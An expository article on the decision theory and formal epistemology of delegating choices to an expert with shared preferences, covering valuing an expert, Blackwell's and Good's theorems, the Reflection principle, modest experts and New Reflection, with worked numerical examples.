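# When to hand over decisions to an agent who shares your preferences

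## What it means to hand over a decision

Delegation to an agent with shared preferences is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and in formal epistemology, which applies probability to questions about rational belief. One agent, the principal, has a choice to make. Another, the expert, wants the same outcomes but may know more, or may judge better from the same facts. The question is when the principal should let the expert choose for her. "Expert" has a broad meaning in this literature. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, apply it to people who are smarter and better informed than you, but also to your own current evidence and to the objective chances.

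Suppose someone offers you a bet, and a friend offers to decide for you whether to take it. Your friend reasons well and wants things to go well for you as much as you do. You must accept or refuse your friend's offer before you learn what your friend thinks of the bet. Nissan-Rozen and Spectre use a similar offer in *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*. In their case, the other person is "completely rational and sympathetic", the bet already looks favourable to you, and you receive a sure payment for giving up the choice. They hold that you must be willing to accept if you think this person's judgement is at least as good as your own. They use that requirement to argue against the view that people who disagree as equals should give each other's opinions equal weight. Whether or not their argument succeeds, the offer is a good test of what you think of someone's judgement, because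 you must respond before you know whether the two of you agree.

### Three policies

*Local Trust*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example of such an offer. Alice is a weather forecaster whose credence in rain tomorrow takes one of four values. (A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1, and a person's credences together obey the laws of probability.) You know how often she has each credence and how often rain follows. One time in fifteen she is certain of rain, and it always rains. A third of the time her credence is 0.75, but rain follows in only 70% of those cases, so she is slightly overconfident. Two-fifths of the time her credence is 0.25, and rain follows in 25% of those cases. The remaining fifth of the time she is certain it will stay dry, and it always does. Before you hear her forecast, your own credence in rain is therefore 0.4.

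Suppose a bet pays 210 dollars if it rains and costs 540 dollars if it stays dry, and you care only about how much money you make on average. The bet is worth taking if your credence in rain is above 0.72.

You could decide using your own current credences. At a credence of 0.4 in winning, the bet has an expected value of 0.4 × 210 − 0.6 × 540 = −240 dollars, so you decline it and neither gain nor lose money.

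If you let Alice decide, she accepts when her credence in rain is 1 or 0.75 and declines otherwise. She is certain of rain one time in fifteen, and accepting then gains 210 dollars, which adds 14 dollars to the expected value. Her credence is 0.75 a third of the time, and accepting then loses 15 dollars on average (0.7 × 210 − 0.3 × 540 = −15), which subtracts 5 dollars. Letting Alice decide therefore has an expected value of 9 dollars.

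Or you could hear her forecast, update on it, and then decide. After a forecast of 1, you would accept, just as she would. After a forecast of 0.75, your own forecast would be only 0.7, and you would decline. This policy is worth the full 14 dollars.

In *Local Trust* the ranking is the same, with your updated credence the best guide to action, Alice's credence next, and your original credence last. Letting Alice decide never does worse in expectation than deciding alone, whatever the bet on rain pays or costs, and for some stakes it does strictly better. Hearing an expert out can never look worse to you than delegating, because once you know the credences of someone who wants what you want, you know what that person would choose. You can then choose the same thing, or something else if your updated opinion favours it.

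A principal who could always hear the expert's opinions with no downside, and who knew how to update on them, would therefore have no need to delegate. Often she can't do this, because there is no time, because the expert may have to act where she can't be present, or because she is unable to take in everything the expert thinks. She must then choose between acting on her own current credences and letting the expert act on credences she doesn't know, and most of the theory is about that choice.

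### Options, utilities and frames

Decision theorists describe any choice by starting with a list of possible worlds, each of which settles everything that matters to the decision. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal. An option assigns a utility to every possible world, so "take the bet" has one utility in the rainy worlds and another in the dry ones. A decision problem is a finite set of options from which someone must pick one.

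The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities across the worlds, with each world weighted by its probability. If there are only two worlds, a and b, and the principal's credences are π, then the expected utility of an option O is

Eπ(O) = π(a) × O(a) + π(b) × O(b).

In the theory of delegation, the rule is that people should pick the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that economists have often used the same formula to describe how people actually choose.

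The discussion so far covers a principal who chooses alone. To evaluate an expert, she has to consider what the expert might believe, which she usually does not know. The standard way to represent this is with a frame, which lists possible worlds and the credences the expert would have in each. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which studies when people should delegate to AI systems, uses a frame with just two worlds.

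| Actual world | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row is a complete set of opinions. The expert is 80% confident of a if a is the actual world, and 90% confident of b if b is. The principal is evenly split between a and b, so π = (0.5, 0.5).

The principal can have credences about the expert's credences because a proposition in the frame is a set of worlds, those in which it is true. "The expert's credence in a is 0.8" is true in world a and false in world b, so the principal's credence in it is her credence in a, which is 0.5. She can also estimate the expert's credence in a. An estimate is the expected value of a quantity under someone's credences, so hers is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. She can coherently make this estimate even though it is slightly below her own credence of 0.5.

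Dorst and colleagues use π for one particular set of credences, whose values the principal knows, and P for the expert's credences, whatever those turn out to be. P works like the phrase "the tallest person in the room", which refers to different people depending on who is there. In the table, P is the first row if a is actual and the second row if b is.

In this small frame, anyone who learned the expert's credences could tell which world was actual. That isn't true of most frames. Alice's forecasts need six worlds, because forecasts of 0.75 and 0.25 can each come before rain or a dry day, while her two certain forecasts each come with only one kind of weather. Learning that Alice's forecast is 0.75 leaves two worlds open, and the principal still has to weigh them herself.

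### Valuing an expert

In the two-world frame, suppose the principal must bet on whether a or b is the actual world. A correct bet has a utility of 1 and an incorrect bet has a utility of −1. If she chooses alone, either bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

If the principal delegates, the outcome depends on what the expert would do in each world. In world a, the expert calculates an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the bet on a and −0.6 for the bet on b, so it bets on a and wins 1. In world b, it calculates 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for the bet on a and 0.8 for the bet on b, so it bets on b and wins 1. The principal gives each world a credence of 0.5, so delegating is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 to her, compared with 0 if she chooses alone.

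The principal expects more from the expert's choice than the expert does. The expert is not sure which world it is in, so it expects to win only 0.6 or 0.8. The principal is even less sure, but she can go through the worlds one at a time and see that the expert favors the right option in each.

One favourable bet shows only that she should delegate that bet. The notion at the centre of the theory is far more demanding. A principal values an expert when, for every decision problem, the expected utility of letting the expert choose is at least as high as that of any option she could pick herself. Dorst and colleagues compare this to a willingness to give someone power of attorney. In symbols, let S be the expert's strategy, which selects in each world w an option S_w with the highest expected utility by the credences the expert has there. Its worth to the principal is

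Eπ(S) = the sum, over all worlds w, of π(w) × S_w(w).

She values the expert if Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O) for every option O in every decision problem, however the expert breaks ties. She calculates both expectations using her own credences, π. The expert's credences affect the comparison only through the choices they lead to.

The expert in the table passes, and a little algebra shows this for simple bets. Suppose a bet pays x in world a and costs y in world b, where x and y are positive. In world a the expert accepts if 0.8x is more than 0.2y, that is, if y is less than 4x. In world b it accepts only if 0.1x is more than 0.9y, that is, if x is more than 9y.

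- If the possible loss is more than four times the possible gain, the expert declines in both worlds. So would the principal, at even odds.
- If the gain is more than nine times the loss, the expert accepts in both worlds, and again so would she.
- Anywhere between those limits, the expert accepts in a and declines in b, which is the right thing to do in each.

So the expert either does what the principal would have done or does better. The same is true of bets that win in b and lose in a, with the four and the nine swapped. The proof is more complicated for problems with many options, but Herrmann and colleagues give an intuitive reason why the result still holds, which is that the expert's credences are closer to the truth than the principal's in each world.

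Delegating can meet the definition without gaining the principal anything, because it only has to be at least as good as deciding for herself. Take a bet that wins 1 in a and loses 9 in b. The expert declines it in both worlds and the principal would decline it too, so she gets 0 either way. She would have done better if she could have heard the expert's credence before deciding. From a reported credence of 0.8 in a, she would have learned that a was actual and accepted the bet. The policy of accepting only on that report would have been worth 0.5.

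A principal can learn a lot from an agent she shouldn't let choose for her, and the gap in value between hearing an agent's opinion and delegating to it can be arbitrarily large. Dorst and colleagues describe an "anti-expert" whose credence in a is 0.2 when a is actual and 0.8 when b is actual. If it must bet on a or b at stakes of 1, it picks the losing side in both worlds, so delegating to it is worth −1. A principal who could hear its opinion first would bet the other way and win in both worlds.

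### What shared preferences assume

All of these calculations used one utility for each option in each world because they assumed that the expert shares the principal's preferences. This is stronger than assuming general goodwill, since the expert must give every outcome exactly the utility the principal gives it. The expert also charges nothing and chooses from the same options the principal would have faced.

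Valuing an expert requires delegation to be free, because valuing covers every decision problem and any fee, however small, makes delegating worse than deciding for oneself in some of them. A principal who expects to gain 1 by delegating the bet on which world is actual would willingly pay a fee of 0.1, but the same fee is a loss on the bet that both she and the expert would decline. A client may still be right to pay a financial adviser, and Herrmann and colleagues use that example to show that people sensibly delegate across differences in values. But such a client accepts a loss on some kinds of decision, so she does not value the adviser in the sense defined here.

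The model makes two further idealisations. First, utility depends only on the option and the world, so the model cannot represent a principal who would rather make her own mistakes. Second, the expert always maximises expected utility given its own credences. Herrmann and colleagues grant that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks, but defend it as a benchmark.

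Economists usually assume that the agent knows the truth but has different preferences from the principal. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), for example, follows a standard model in which the agent observes the true state of affairs but always prefers a somewhat higher action than the principal does, so she has to decide how much discretion to allow it. If the agent shared her preferences, she could let it choose freely, because it would take her ideal action every time. When the agent shares her preferences but may be wrong, her decision depends entirely on what she thinks of its beliefs.

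The definition of valuing is of little practical use to the principal, since no one can check every possible decision problem. She needs a condition that concerns only how her credences should respond to the expert's. Under Reflection, a principal who learns the expert's credences adopts exactly those credences. Under Total Trust, for any quantity and any number t, a principal who learns that the expert's estimate of the quantity is at least t ends up with an estimate of at least t herself.

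## The value of information and the reflection principle, 1950s to 1990

The definition of valuing an expert covers every decision problem. Statisticians were already using a similar definition in the early 1950s to specify when one source of information is better than another for anyone making a decision.

### Comparing sources of information

Statisticians call a source of information an experiment if it produces a result whose probability depends on the state of the world. Suppose the principal owns an underground oil tank that may be leaking. A pressure test comes out positive 80% of the time if the tank is leaking and 5% of the time if it is sound. An assistant reads the gauge for her. He hates to bring bad news, so he reports half of the positive results as negative, but he reports every negative result correctly.

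| State of the tank | Gauge positive | Gauge negative | Assistant reports positive | Assistant reports negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sound | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

The assistant's report is a garbling of the test, which means that it adds noise to the result but no information about the tank. If the principal could see the gauge herself, she could imitate his reports by tossing a coin after each positive result. She could therefore use the gauge to follow any policy that she could follow using his reports, with the same chances of success. So seeing the gauge is at least as good for her as getting his reports, whatever she has to decide.

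Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for experiments in general. He also proved the converse for cases with only two possible states: if one experiment serves every decision maker at least as well as another, the second must be a garbling of the first. He left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this restriction. Economists now usually say, as Li and Zhou (2015) do in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, that one experiment is more informative than another if and only if it is worth more to every expected-utility maximiser.

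Because this ranking covers every decision, it leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose a soil sensor always goes off when a tank leaks, but also goes off half the time when the tank is sound. A camera detects only half of all leaks but never raises a false alarm. The principal's credence in a leak is 0.2, and leaving a leaking tank alone would lower her utility by 100 units. If sealing the tank lowers her utility by 15 units, the sensor is better for her, with an expected utility of −9 against −11.5 for the camera. If sealing lowers it by 50 units, the camera is better, at −15 against −20. Since each is better for one of these decisions, neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

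A more informative experiment also spreads the principal's possible credences further apart. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* develops a version of this result. Starting from a credence of 0.2 in a leak, she moves to 0.8 if she sees a positive gauge and to 0.05 if she sees a negative one. With the assistant's reports, she moves to 0.8 or to about 0.133. When he reports a negative result, the gauge was positive one time in nine, so her credence is 1/9 × 0.8 + 8/9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.133. Her credence after a report is the weighted average of the credences she might have reached by seeing the gauge herself. Blackwell proved that one experiment is a garbling of another exactly when the credences they produce can be related in this way.

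### Good's theorem

Ignoring a result is the most extreme way to garble it, so no one should expect to do worse by seeing a free result than by ignoring it. The statistician I. J. Good published a short, direct proof of this in 1967.

Suppose the principal can seal the tank for 15 units. If her credence in a leak is 0.2, the expected utility is −20 for leaving the tank alone and −15 for sealing it, so without the test she seals it. Now suppose she can read the gauge first, for free.

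- The gauge is positive with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. Her credence in a leak rises to 0.8, and she seals the tank, for −15.
- The gauge is negative with probability 0.8. Her credence falls to 0.05, and she leaves the tank alone, for an expected utility of −5.

Reading the gauge first is worth 0.2 × (−15) + 0.8 × (−5) = −7, which is 8 units better than deciding without it.

The general proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out step by step, uses the same comparison. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the possible results, and let O* be the option that looks best before any of them is known. The expected utility of choosing O* now is the average of its expected utilities after each result:

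Eπ(O*) = the sum, over all results e, of π(e) × Eπ(O* | e).

If the principal waits, she will choose whichever option is best after the result she sees. That option is at least as good as O* after every result, because O* is still available. The value of waiting is therefore

the sum, over all results e, of π(e) × (the highest Eπ(O | e) among the options O),

and no term in this sum is smaller than the matching term in the first one. Waiting is strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another option better than O*.

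The idea is older than Good's paper. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he wrote in the 1920s, proved that free knowledge raises the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954. Ramsey plotted the value of the best available choice against the decision maker's credence and showed that the curve bends upwards. In the tank example, the value falls from 0 to −15 as the credence in a leak rises from 0 to 0.15, and stays at −15 for higher credences because sealing is then the better choice. The test moves the principal to a credence of either 0.05 or 0.8. At her present credence of 0.2, the curve is at −15 and a straight line between those two points on it is at −7, so the test is worth the difference of 8.

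### What the proof assumes

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" if it is meant to hold always. The proof needs several assumptions, and Skyrms gives a case in which each of the main ones fails.

The information has to be free, and getting it must not change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, but he uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

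The principal must also be certain that she will update by conditioning and then choose the best option by her new credences. Conditioning means that her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given the result. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to implant a worm in his brain that will make him condition on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Neither should want the information if they will have to act on it.

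The theorem requires that exactly one of the possible results be true, and it assumes that the principal learns for certain which one. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that she doesn't need to be certain. If the gauge is fogged and a glance leaves her only 90% confident that it reads positive, the theorem still holds as long as the glance changes her other opinions only through her opinion about the reading.

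Finally, the theorem depends on how the principal evaluates her options. It fails if she follows evidential decision theory, in which an act is judged by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. Suppose she can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and nothing if it was that she would take both. She takes only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms adds a free look inside the closed box before the choice. By her own theory she should refuse to look, because after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. Delegation theorists usually avoid this problem by using Savage's framework,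 in which choosing an option has no bearing on which world is actual.

### From learning to delegating

Suppose that an inspector reads the gauge and the principal never learns the result. The inspector shares her preferences, began with the same credences, knows everything else she knows and updates by conditioning. His credence in a leak is 0.8 after a positive result, so he seals the tank, and 0.05 after a negative result, so he leaves it alone. Letting him decide is therefore worth −7 to her, the same as reading the gauge herself.

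The same substitution works for any decision problem. After each result, an agent like this chooses the option the principal would have chosen if she had seen that result, so Good's proof applies unchanged to his choices. She therefore values him, by the definition of valuing.

His extra evidence would not by itself justify letting him decide. Suppose another inspector reads the same gauge and also updates correctly, but starts with a credence of only 0.01 in a leak. A positive result raises his credence to about 0.14, just below the 0.15 at which sealing becomes worthwhile, so he leaves the tank alone whatever the gauge shows. Letting him decide is worth −20 to the principal, compared with −15 if she decides without any test, so she should keep the decision even though he knows more than she does and shares her preferences.

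The principal agrees in advance with the first inspector's conclusions and disagrees with the second's. If she learned that the first inspector's credence in a leak was 0.8, hers would be 0.8 too. If she learned that the second inspector's credence was 0.14, she could infer that the gauge was positive, and her own credence would again be 0.8.

### Reflection and its three experts

Reflection is the general form of the principal's attitude to the first inspector. Let ρ stand for a particular set of credences that the expert might turn out to have. Then for every proposition q,

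π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

In words, her credence in q, given that the expert's credences are ρ, is the credence ρ assigns to q. The rule also applies if she learns only one of the expert's credences. If she learns only that the expert is 60% confident of rain, she becomes 60% confident too, because she would be 60% confident whatever the expert's other credences were.

Philosophers proposed versions of this principle for different experts, and Dorst and colleagues treat them all as instances of it. David Lewis's 1980 version was about objective chance. If you learn that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 0.7. Lewis made an exception for people who have evidence about the outcome that doesn't come from knowing its chance, such as a trustworthy report from the future.

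In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that you should treat your future self as an expert. If you suppose that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain, then on that supposition you should be 25% confident now. He defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose the tank's owner today has a credence of 0.2 that the tank leaks, and is sure that tomorrow, for whatever reason, her credence will be 0.1. Today she accepts a bet that wins 84 if the tank leaks and loses 16 if it is sound, because she expects to gain 4. Tomorrow she will accept a bet that loses 85 if the tank leaks and wins 15 if it is sound, because she will expect to gain 5. Together the bets lose her 1 whether or not the tank leaks.

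Haim Gaifman used the term "expert" in 1988 for anyone whose probabilities you would adopt in this way. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that someone who treats a weather forecaster as an expert trusts both her information and her judgement, which is the way she forms opinions from that information. The second inspector has the information, but the principal does not share his judgement.

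### Drink, sirens and forgotten breakfasts

Van Fraassen's version was the most controversial, because people can foresee that their future opinions will be bad. Elga describes two of the standard cases. In David Christensen's, Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive well, but he would be foolish to share that confidence now. In William Talbott's, Joe remembers having sushi for breakfast today and expects to have forgotten it in a year, which gives him no reason to doubt it now. Skyrms uses the story of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe. Drugs that distort judgement raise the same problem as Bob's drinking.

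Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, responded to critics who had used examples like these. He no longer relied on Dutch books, which he thought rested on a model of decision that might be too simple. He instead considered a weather forecaster who announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, even though his own procedures guarantee that his morning forecast will be below 20%. The evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one, and 50% can't be the best estimate of a number that is sure to be below 20%. Van Fraassen concluded that your present opinion must lie within the range of opinions you think you may later hold.

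Anyone who values an expert must satisfy that requirement with respect to the expert's possible opinions. If the expert's credence in q were certain to be higher than the principal's, the expert would accept some bets on q that she expected to lose. But the requirement is too weak to justify delegation. A principal who is evenly split between a and b satisfies it with respect to the anti-expert, whose possible credences in a are 0.2 and 0.8. Her credence in a even equals her estimate of the anti-expert's credence, as Dorst and colleagues note, yet she should not delegate to it.

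Other replies keep the full principle and explain why it does not apply to Bob. Skyrms holds that satisfying Reflection shows that you regard a coming change of opinion as a learning experience. Ulysses does not regard hearing the song as a learning experience, so he takes precautions against hearing it and against acting on it if he does. Huttegger's *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge* (2014) derives Reflection from the similar idea that genuine learning cannot foreseeably lead you to make worse decisions than you could have made before.

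Elga says that, in cases of memory loss, Joe should adopt the credence his future self would have if reminded of the evidence he had forgotten. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps van Fraassen's principle for favourable changes of opinion and adds a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting.

Bob's and Joe's cases seem to be decisive objections to the claim that rationality always requires deference to one's future self, but they are much weaker objections to Reflection as a test for delegation. Bob should not let his midnight self decide whether to drive, and his refusal to adopt that self's confidence is a good sign of this. Elga's repair for memory loss would not make it safe for Joe to delegate either. If Joe leaves a bet about this morning's breakfast to his future self, that self will act on the credences he actually has, without the missing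 memory.

### When valuing and reflecting coincide

If an expert is certain of its own credences, a principal values the expert if and only if she satisfies Reflection towards it. Dorst and colleagues credit this equivalence to Skyrms (1990) and Huttegger (2014). Below, ρ is any set of credences that the principal thinks the expert might have, so π(P = ρ) > 0.

First suppose that she satisfies Reflection. The expert's choice depends only on its credences, so it chooses the same option, S_ρ, in every world where its credences are ρ. Since it maximises expected utility, Eρ(S_ρ) is at least as high as Eρ(O) for any other option O. By Reflection, the principal's expectations given that P = ρ are the same as those under ρ. Therefore

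Eπ(S_ρ | P = ρ) ≥ Eπ(O | P = ρ).

This holds for every ρ, so multiplying each side by π(P = ρ) and summing over ρ gives Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O), which is what valuing requires. This is Good's proof, with the expert's possible credences in place of an experiment's possible results.

Suppose she violates Reflection. Then for some ρ and some proposition q, her credence in q given that P = ρ differs from ρ(q). Call her credence s and the expert's r, and suppose s is lower than r. (If s is higher, the same argument works with "not q" in place of q.) Pick a number t between s and r, and offer the expert a conditional bet.

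- If the expert's credences are anything other than ρ, the bet is off and pays 0.
- If they are ρ and q is true, the bet pays 1 − t.
- If they are ρ and q is false, the bet loses t.

An expert with credences ρ is certain that the bet is on. It expects to gain r(1 − t) − (1 − r)t = r − t, which is positive, so it accepts. An expert with any other credences may accept or decline, but the payoff is 0 either way. The principal therefore expects the delegated choice to be worth π(P = ρ) × (s − t), which is negative. She could get 0 by declining the bet herself, so she does not value the expert.

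For the second inspector, the bet could win 50 units if the tank is sound, lose 50 if it leaks, and be on only if his credence in a leak is 0.14. When the bet is on, he expects to gain about 36, so he accepts. The principal thinks the bet has a 0.2 probability of being on, and she expects to lose 30 if it is. She therefore expects to lose 6 units by letting him decide.

A principal fails to value an expert if she thinks the expert might have even one set of credences, however unlikely, that she would not adopt herself. Elga would follow his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but he would conclude that she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. He thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised circumstances, and the equivalence means that the same holds for a standing preference for letting someone else decide.

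The equivalence between valuing an expert and satisfying Reflection depends on the expert being certain of its own credences. In the two-world frame, the expert's credence in a is 0.8 in world a and 0.1 in the other world. This expert is modest, since in world a it is only 80% sure that its credences are the ones it has there. The principal still values it, but she violates Reflection, because if she learned that its credence in a was 0.8, she would be certain of a rather than 80% confident.

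## Experts who doubt their own judgement, 1980 to 2013

An expert is modest if it is not certain that its own credences are the expert's. "The expert" here is a description, which someone can fit without knowing it. Suppose the principal wants to know whether to drill a well. Two geologists, Bob and Carol, have each written down their credences. Her drilling firm knows which of them is the better judge and will decide using that person's credences. The principal doesn't know who that is, and neither does Bob, who is only 80% confident that he is the better judge. He also knows that Carol expects the site to be dry, so his doubts about himself make him less confident that there is water.

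| Bob's credences | Water | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is the better judge | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Carol is the better judge | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Adding the first column gives Bob a credence of 0.65 in water.

### Why Reflection breaks down

Let ρ stand for Bob's credences. Carol's are different, so "Bob is the better judge" is true exactly when P = ρ. Reflection requires that, for every proposition q,

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

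Now let q be the proposition that Bob is the better judge.

- On the left is the principal's credence that Bob is the better judge, given that he is. By the definition of conditional probability, this is π(P = ρ) divided by π(P = ρ), which is 1.
- On the right is Bob's own credence that he is the better judge, which is 0.8.

Reflection therefore requires 1 to equal 0.8. This contradiction arises if the principal gives any positive credence to Bob being the better judge. She can satisfy Reflection only if she is certain that whoever is the expert has no doubt about being the expert.

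The principal can't avoid the problem by applying the rule only when she learns a single one of the expert's credences, as Elga (2013) shows in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*. Suppose Carol's credence that Bob is the better judge is 0.3. If the principal learned only that the expert had this credence, she could tell that the expert was Carol. Her credence that Bob was the better judge should then be 0, but the rule would make it 0.3.

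### Chances that might have been different

The problem first came up for objective chance. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis (1980) called his version of Reflection the Principal Principle. He also wanted to believe the broadly Humean doctrine that all facts about the world are particular facts or combinations of them. If the doctrine is true, chances must depend on what actually happens. One natural proposal is that the correct theory of chance is the one that best fits the whole pattern of outcomes, past and future.

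A crude version of the proposal shows the problem. Suppose a world contains only four coin tosses, and the chance of heads is simply the proportion that land heads. If two of the four land heads, the chance of heads is 1/2, so before the first toss the chance of four heads in a row is 1/16. But if all four had landed heads, the chance of heads would have been 1. Only six of the sixteen possible sequences contain exactly two heads, so according to the chances themselves, the probability that the chance of heads is 1/2 is only 0.375. This makes chance a modest expert in this world. By the Principal Principle, someone who learned that the chance of heads was 1/2 should have a credence of 1/16 in four heads. Yet that person could work out that exactly two tosses land heads, so the credence should be 0.

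Philosophers call a future like the four heads an undermining future. Lewis's own argument was more general. By the Principal Principle, the chance of any proposition equals the credence a reasonable person would have in it after learning the complete history so far and the complete theory of chance. That person would be certain of the theory, so its chance must be 1. But long before the pattern of outcomes is complete, there is some chance of a very different pattern, which would make a different theory true. Lewis considered avoiding this contradiction by supposing that chance depends on history in the same way in every possible world. He found this hard to believe, because all perfectly reasonable people who knew the whole history so far would then need to have exactly the same credences.

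By 1994, after work by Michael Thau and by Hall in *Correcting the guide to objective chance* (1994), Lewis had accepted an amended principle, though he was never fully satisfied with it. Others have questioned whether he needed to amend anything. Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?* that the Principal Principle might not contradict the Humean doctrine, and in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too* (2002) that the original principle could survive even if Lewis had to give up a reformulation of it. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), Hall denied that having to modify the principle is a serious drawback for Humeans. In 2016 Gordon Belot used undermining futures to raise a further difficulty for Humean theories, but Hoefer (2018) replied that these theories face no new problem.

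This dispute matters a great deal for the theory of chance but much less for delegation, because we don't need a Humean theory to recognise that a geologist can doubt his own judgement.

### The unmarked clock

Your own evidence can also be a modest expert, if "the expert's credences" means the credences it would be rational for you to have. *Rational Reflection* (Christensen 2010) shows how, with an example adapted from Timothy Williamson. Chloe looks at a clock face that has a minute hand but no markings. The hand jumps a minute at a time and is now at 21 minutes past the hour. She can't see well enough to tell exactly where it is. The rational credences for her are 0.3 in 21, 0.2 in each of 20 and 22, and 0.1 in each of 19 and 23, with the rest spread over positions further away. If the hand were somewhere else, the same pattern centred on that position would be rational for her. She then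 receives a chart of the rational credences for all sixty positions, and she is certain that it is correct.

Chloe knows from the chart that her rational credence in the hand being at 21 is 0.3 if and only if the hand is at 21. So if she learned that the rational credence was 0.3, she should become certain that the hand was at 21, but Reflection would leave her credence at 0.3. Exempting propositions about the expert from Reflection would not help, because this proposition is about the position of a clock hand.

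Reflection also implies that her present credence should be an average of the credences she thinks might be rational, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For the proposition that the hand is at 21, the main terms are

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.19,

and the more distant positions add very little. But according to the chart she should be at 0.3. So Chloe has a credence that she thinks is probably too high and certainly not too low.

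That is usually a good reason to change one's mind. Christensen compares Chloe with Brayden, a Republican who is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. Brayden then learns that he almost always overestimates the probability of things he dislikes and never underestimates it. He should become less confident, which raises the question of why Chloe shouldn't.

Elga's answer uses a slightly different clock, which reads 12:17. You are 99% confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17, with your confidence split about equally among 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. If the time were 12:18, it would be rational to split your confidence about equally among 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19, and so to be only 66% confident that the time was within a minute of 12:17. So you think 99% is probably too high. But if you learned that 66% was the rational level of confidence, you could infer that the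 time was 12:16 or 12:18. Both are within a minute of 12:17, so your confidence should rise to 100%.

If an optimist is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed and learns that the rational level of confidence is 66%, he should normally drop to about 66%. He can't infer from that level that the talks will succeed. Elga concludes that nothing is wrong with your opinions about the clock, and that the requirement to average is mistaken.

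One could instead deny that it is ever rational to be unsure what it is rational to believe. Elga argues against this with the case of a pilot. Ground control warns the pilot of a 99% chance that his air is about to lose oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. In fact his air stays normal and his reasoning is perfect, but until he learns this, he would be overconfident to be certain that his credences are rational. Elga calls insisting on such certainty "desperate". Elga is also unwilling to say that beliefs about what is rational place no constraint on other beliefs. Someone who is certain that the evidence makes it rational to be 99% confident of rain, but is only 1% confident of it, is clearly unreasonable.

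McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones, so the criticisms of Reflection based on the clock fail. If this is right, it protects Reflection as a principle about ideal agents, but it is little help to the principal, who has to choose among experts who may well make systematic errors.

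### New Reflection

Hall's repair, which Elga adopts for rational belief, starts from a panel of people who each might be the true expert. Suppose one of them is called Sherlock. What should your credence in rain tomorrow be, given that Sherlock is the true expert and that many people will be using umbrellas tomorrow? It should not be Sherlock's present credence in rain, because he may not know about the umbrellas. It should be his credence in rain given that many people will be using them. Sherlock may also not know that he is the true expert, and the same reasoning applies to that. The resulting principle is New Reflection:

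π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

When the principal learns the expert's credences, she adopts the credences the expert would have if it learned the same thing. Bob's credence in water, given that he is the better judge, is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the principal's should be 0.75 too. She should not adopt his credence of 0.65, because he reached it partly by allowing for the possibility that Carol is the better judge.

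The contradiction disappears, because both sides of the equation are now 1 when q is the proposition that Bob is the better judge. The clock is no longer a problem either. Given that the rational credences are the ones for 21, Chloe should be certain that the hand is at 21, and those credences, updated on the same information, also assign 1 to it. Given any other row of the chart, both values are 0. Her present credence should be the weighted average, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, which matches the chart. If an expert is certain to be immodest, it learns nothing new from the information that it is the expert, so New Reflection is the same as Reflection.

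Elga also derives a special case of New Reflection from the much weaker principle that anyone who is certain exactly which credences are rational for her should have those credences. In this case, a rational agent knows that rational agents update by conditioning, and she is about to learn which credences were rational for her this morning. If she learns that they were ρ, she is then certain that the rational credences for her now are ρ updated on that fact, so by the weaker principle she has those credences. But she got her present credences by updating her own morning credences on the same fact, so the two sets of updated credences must be equal, as New Reflection requires.

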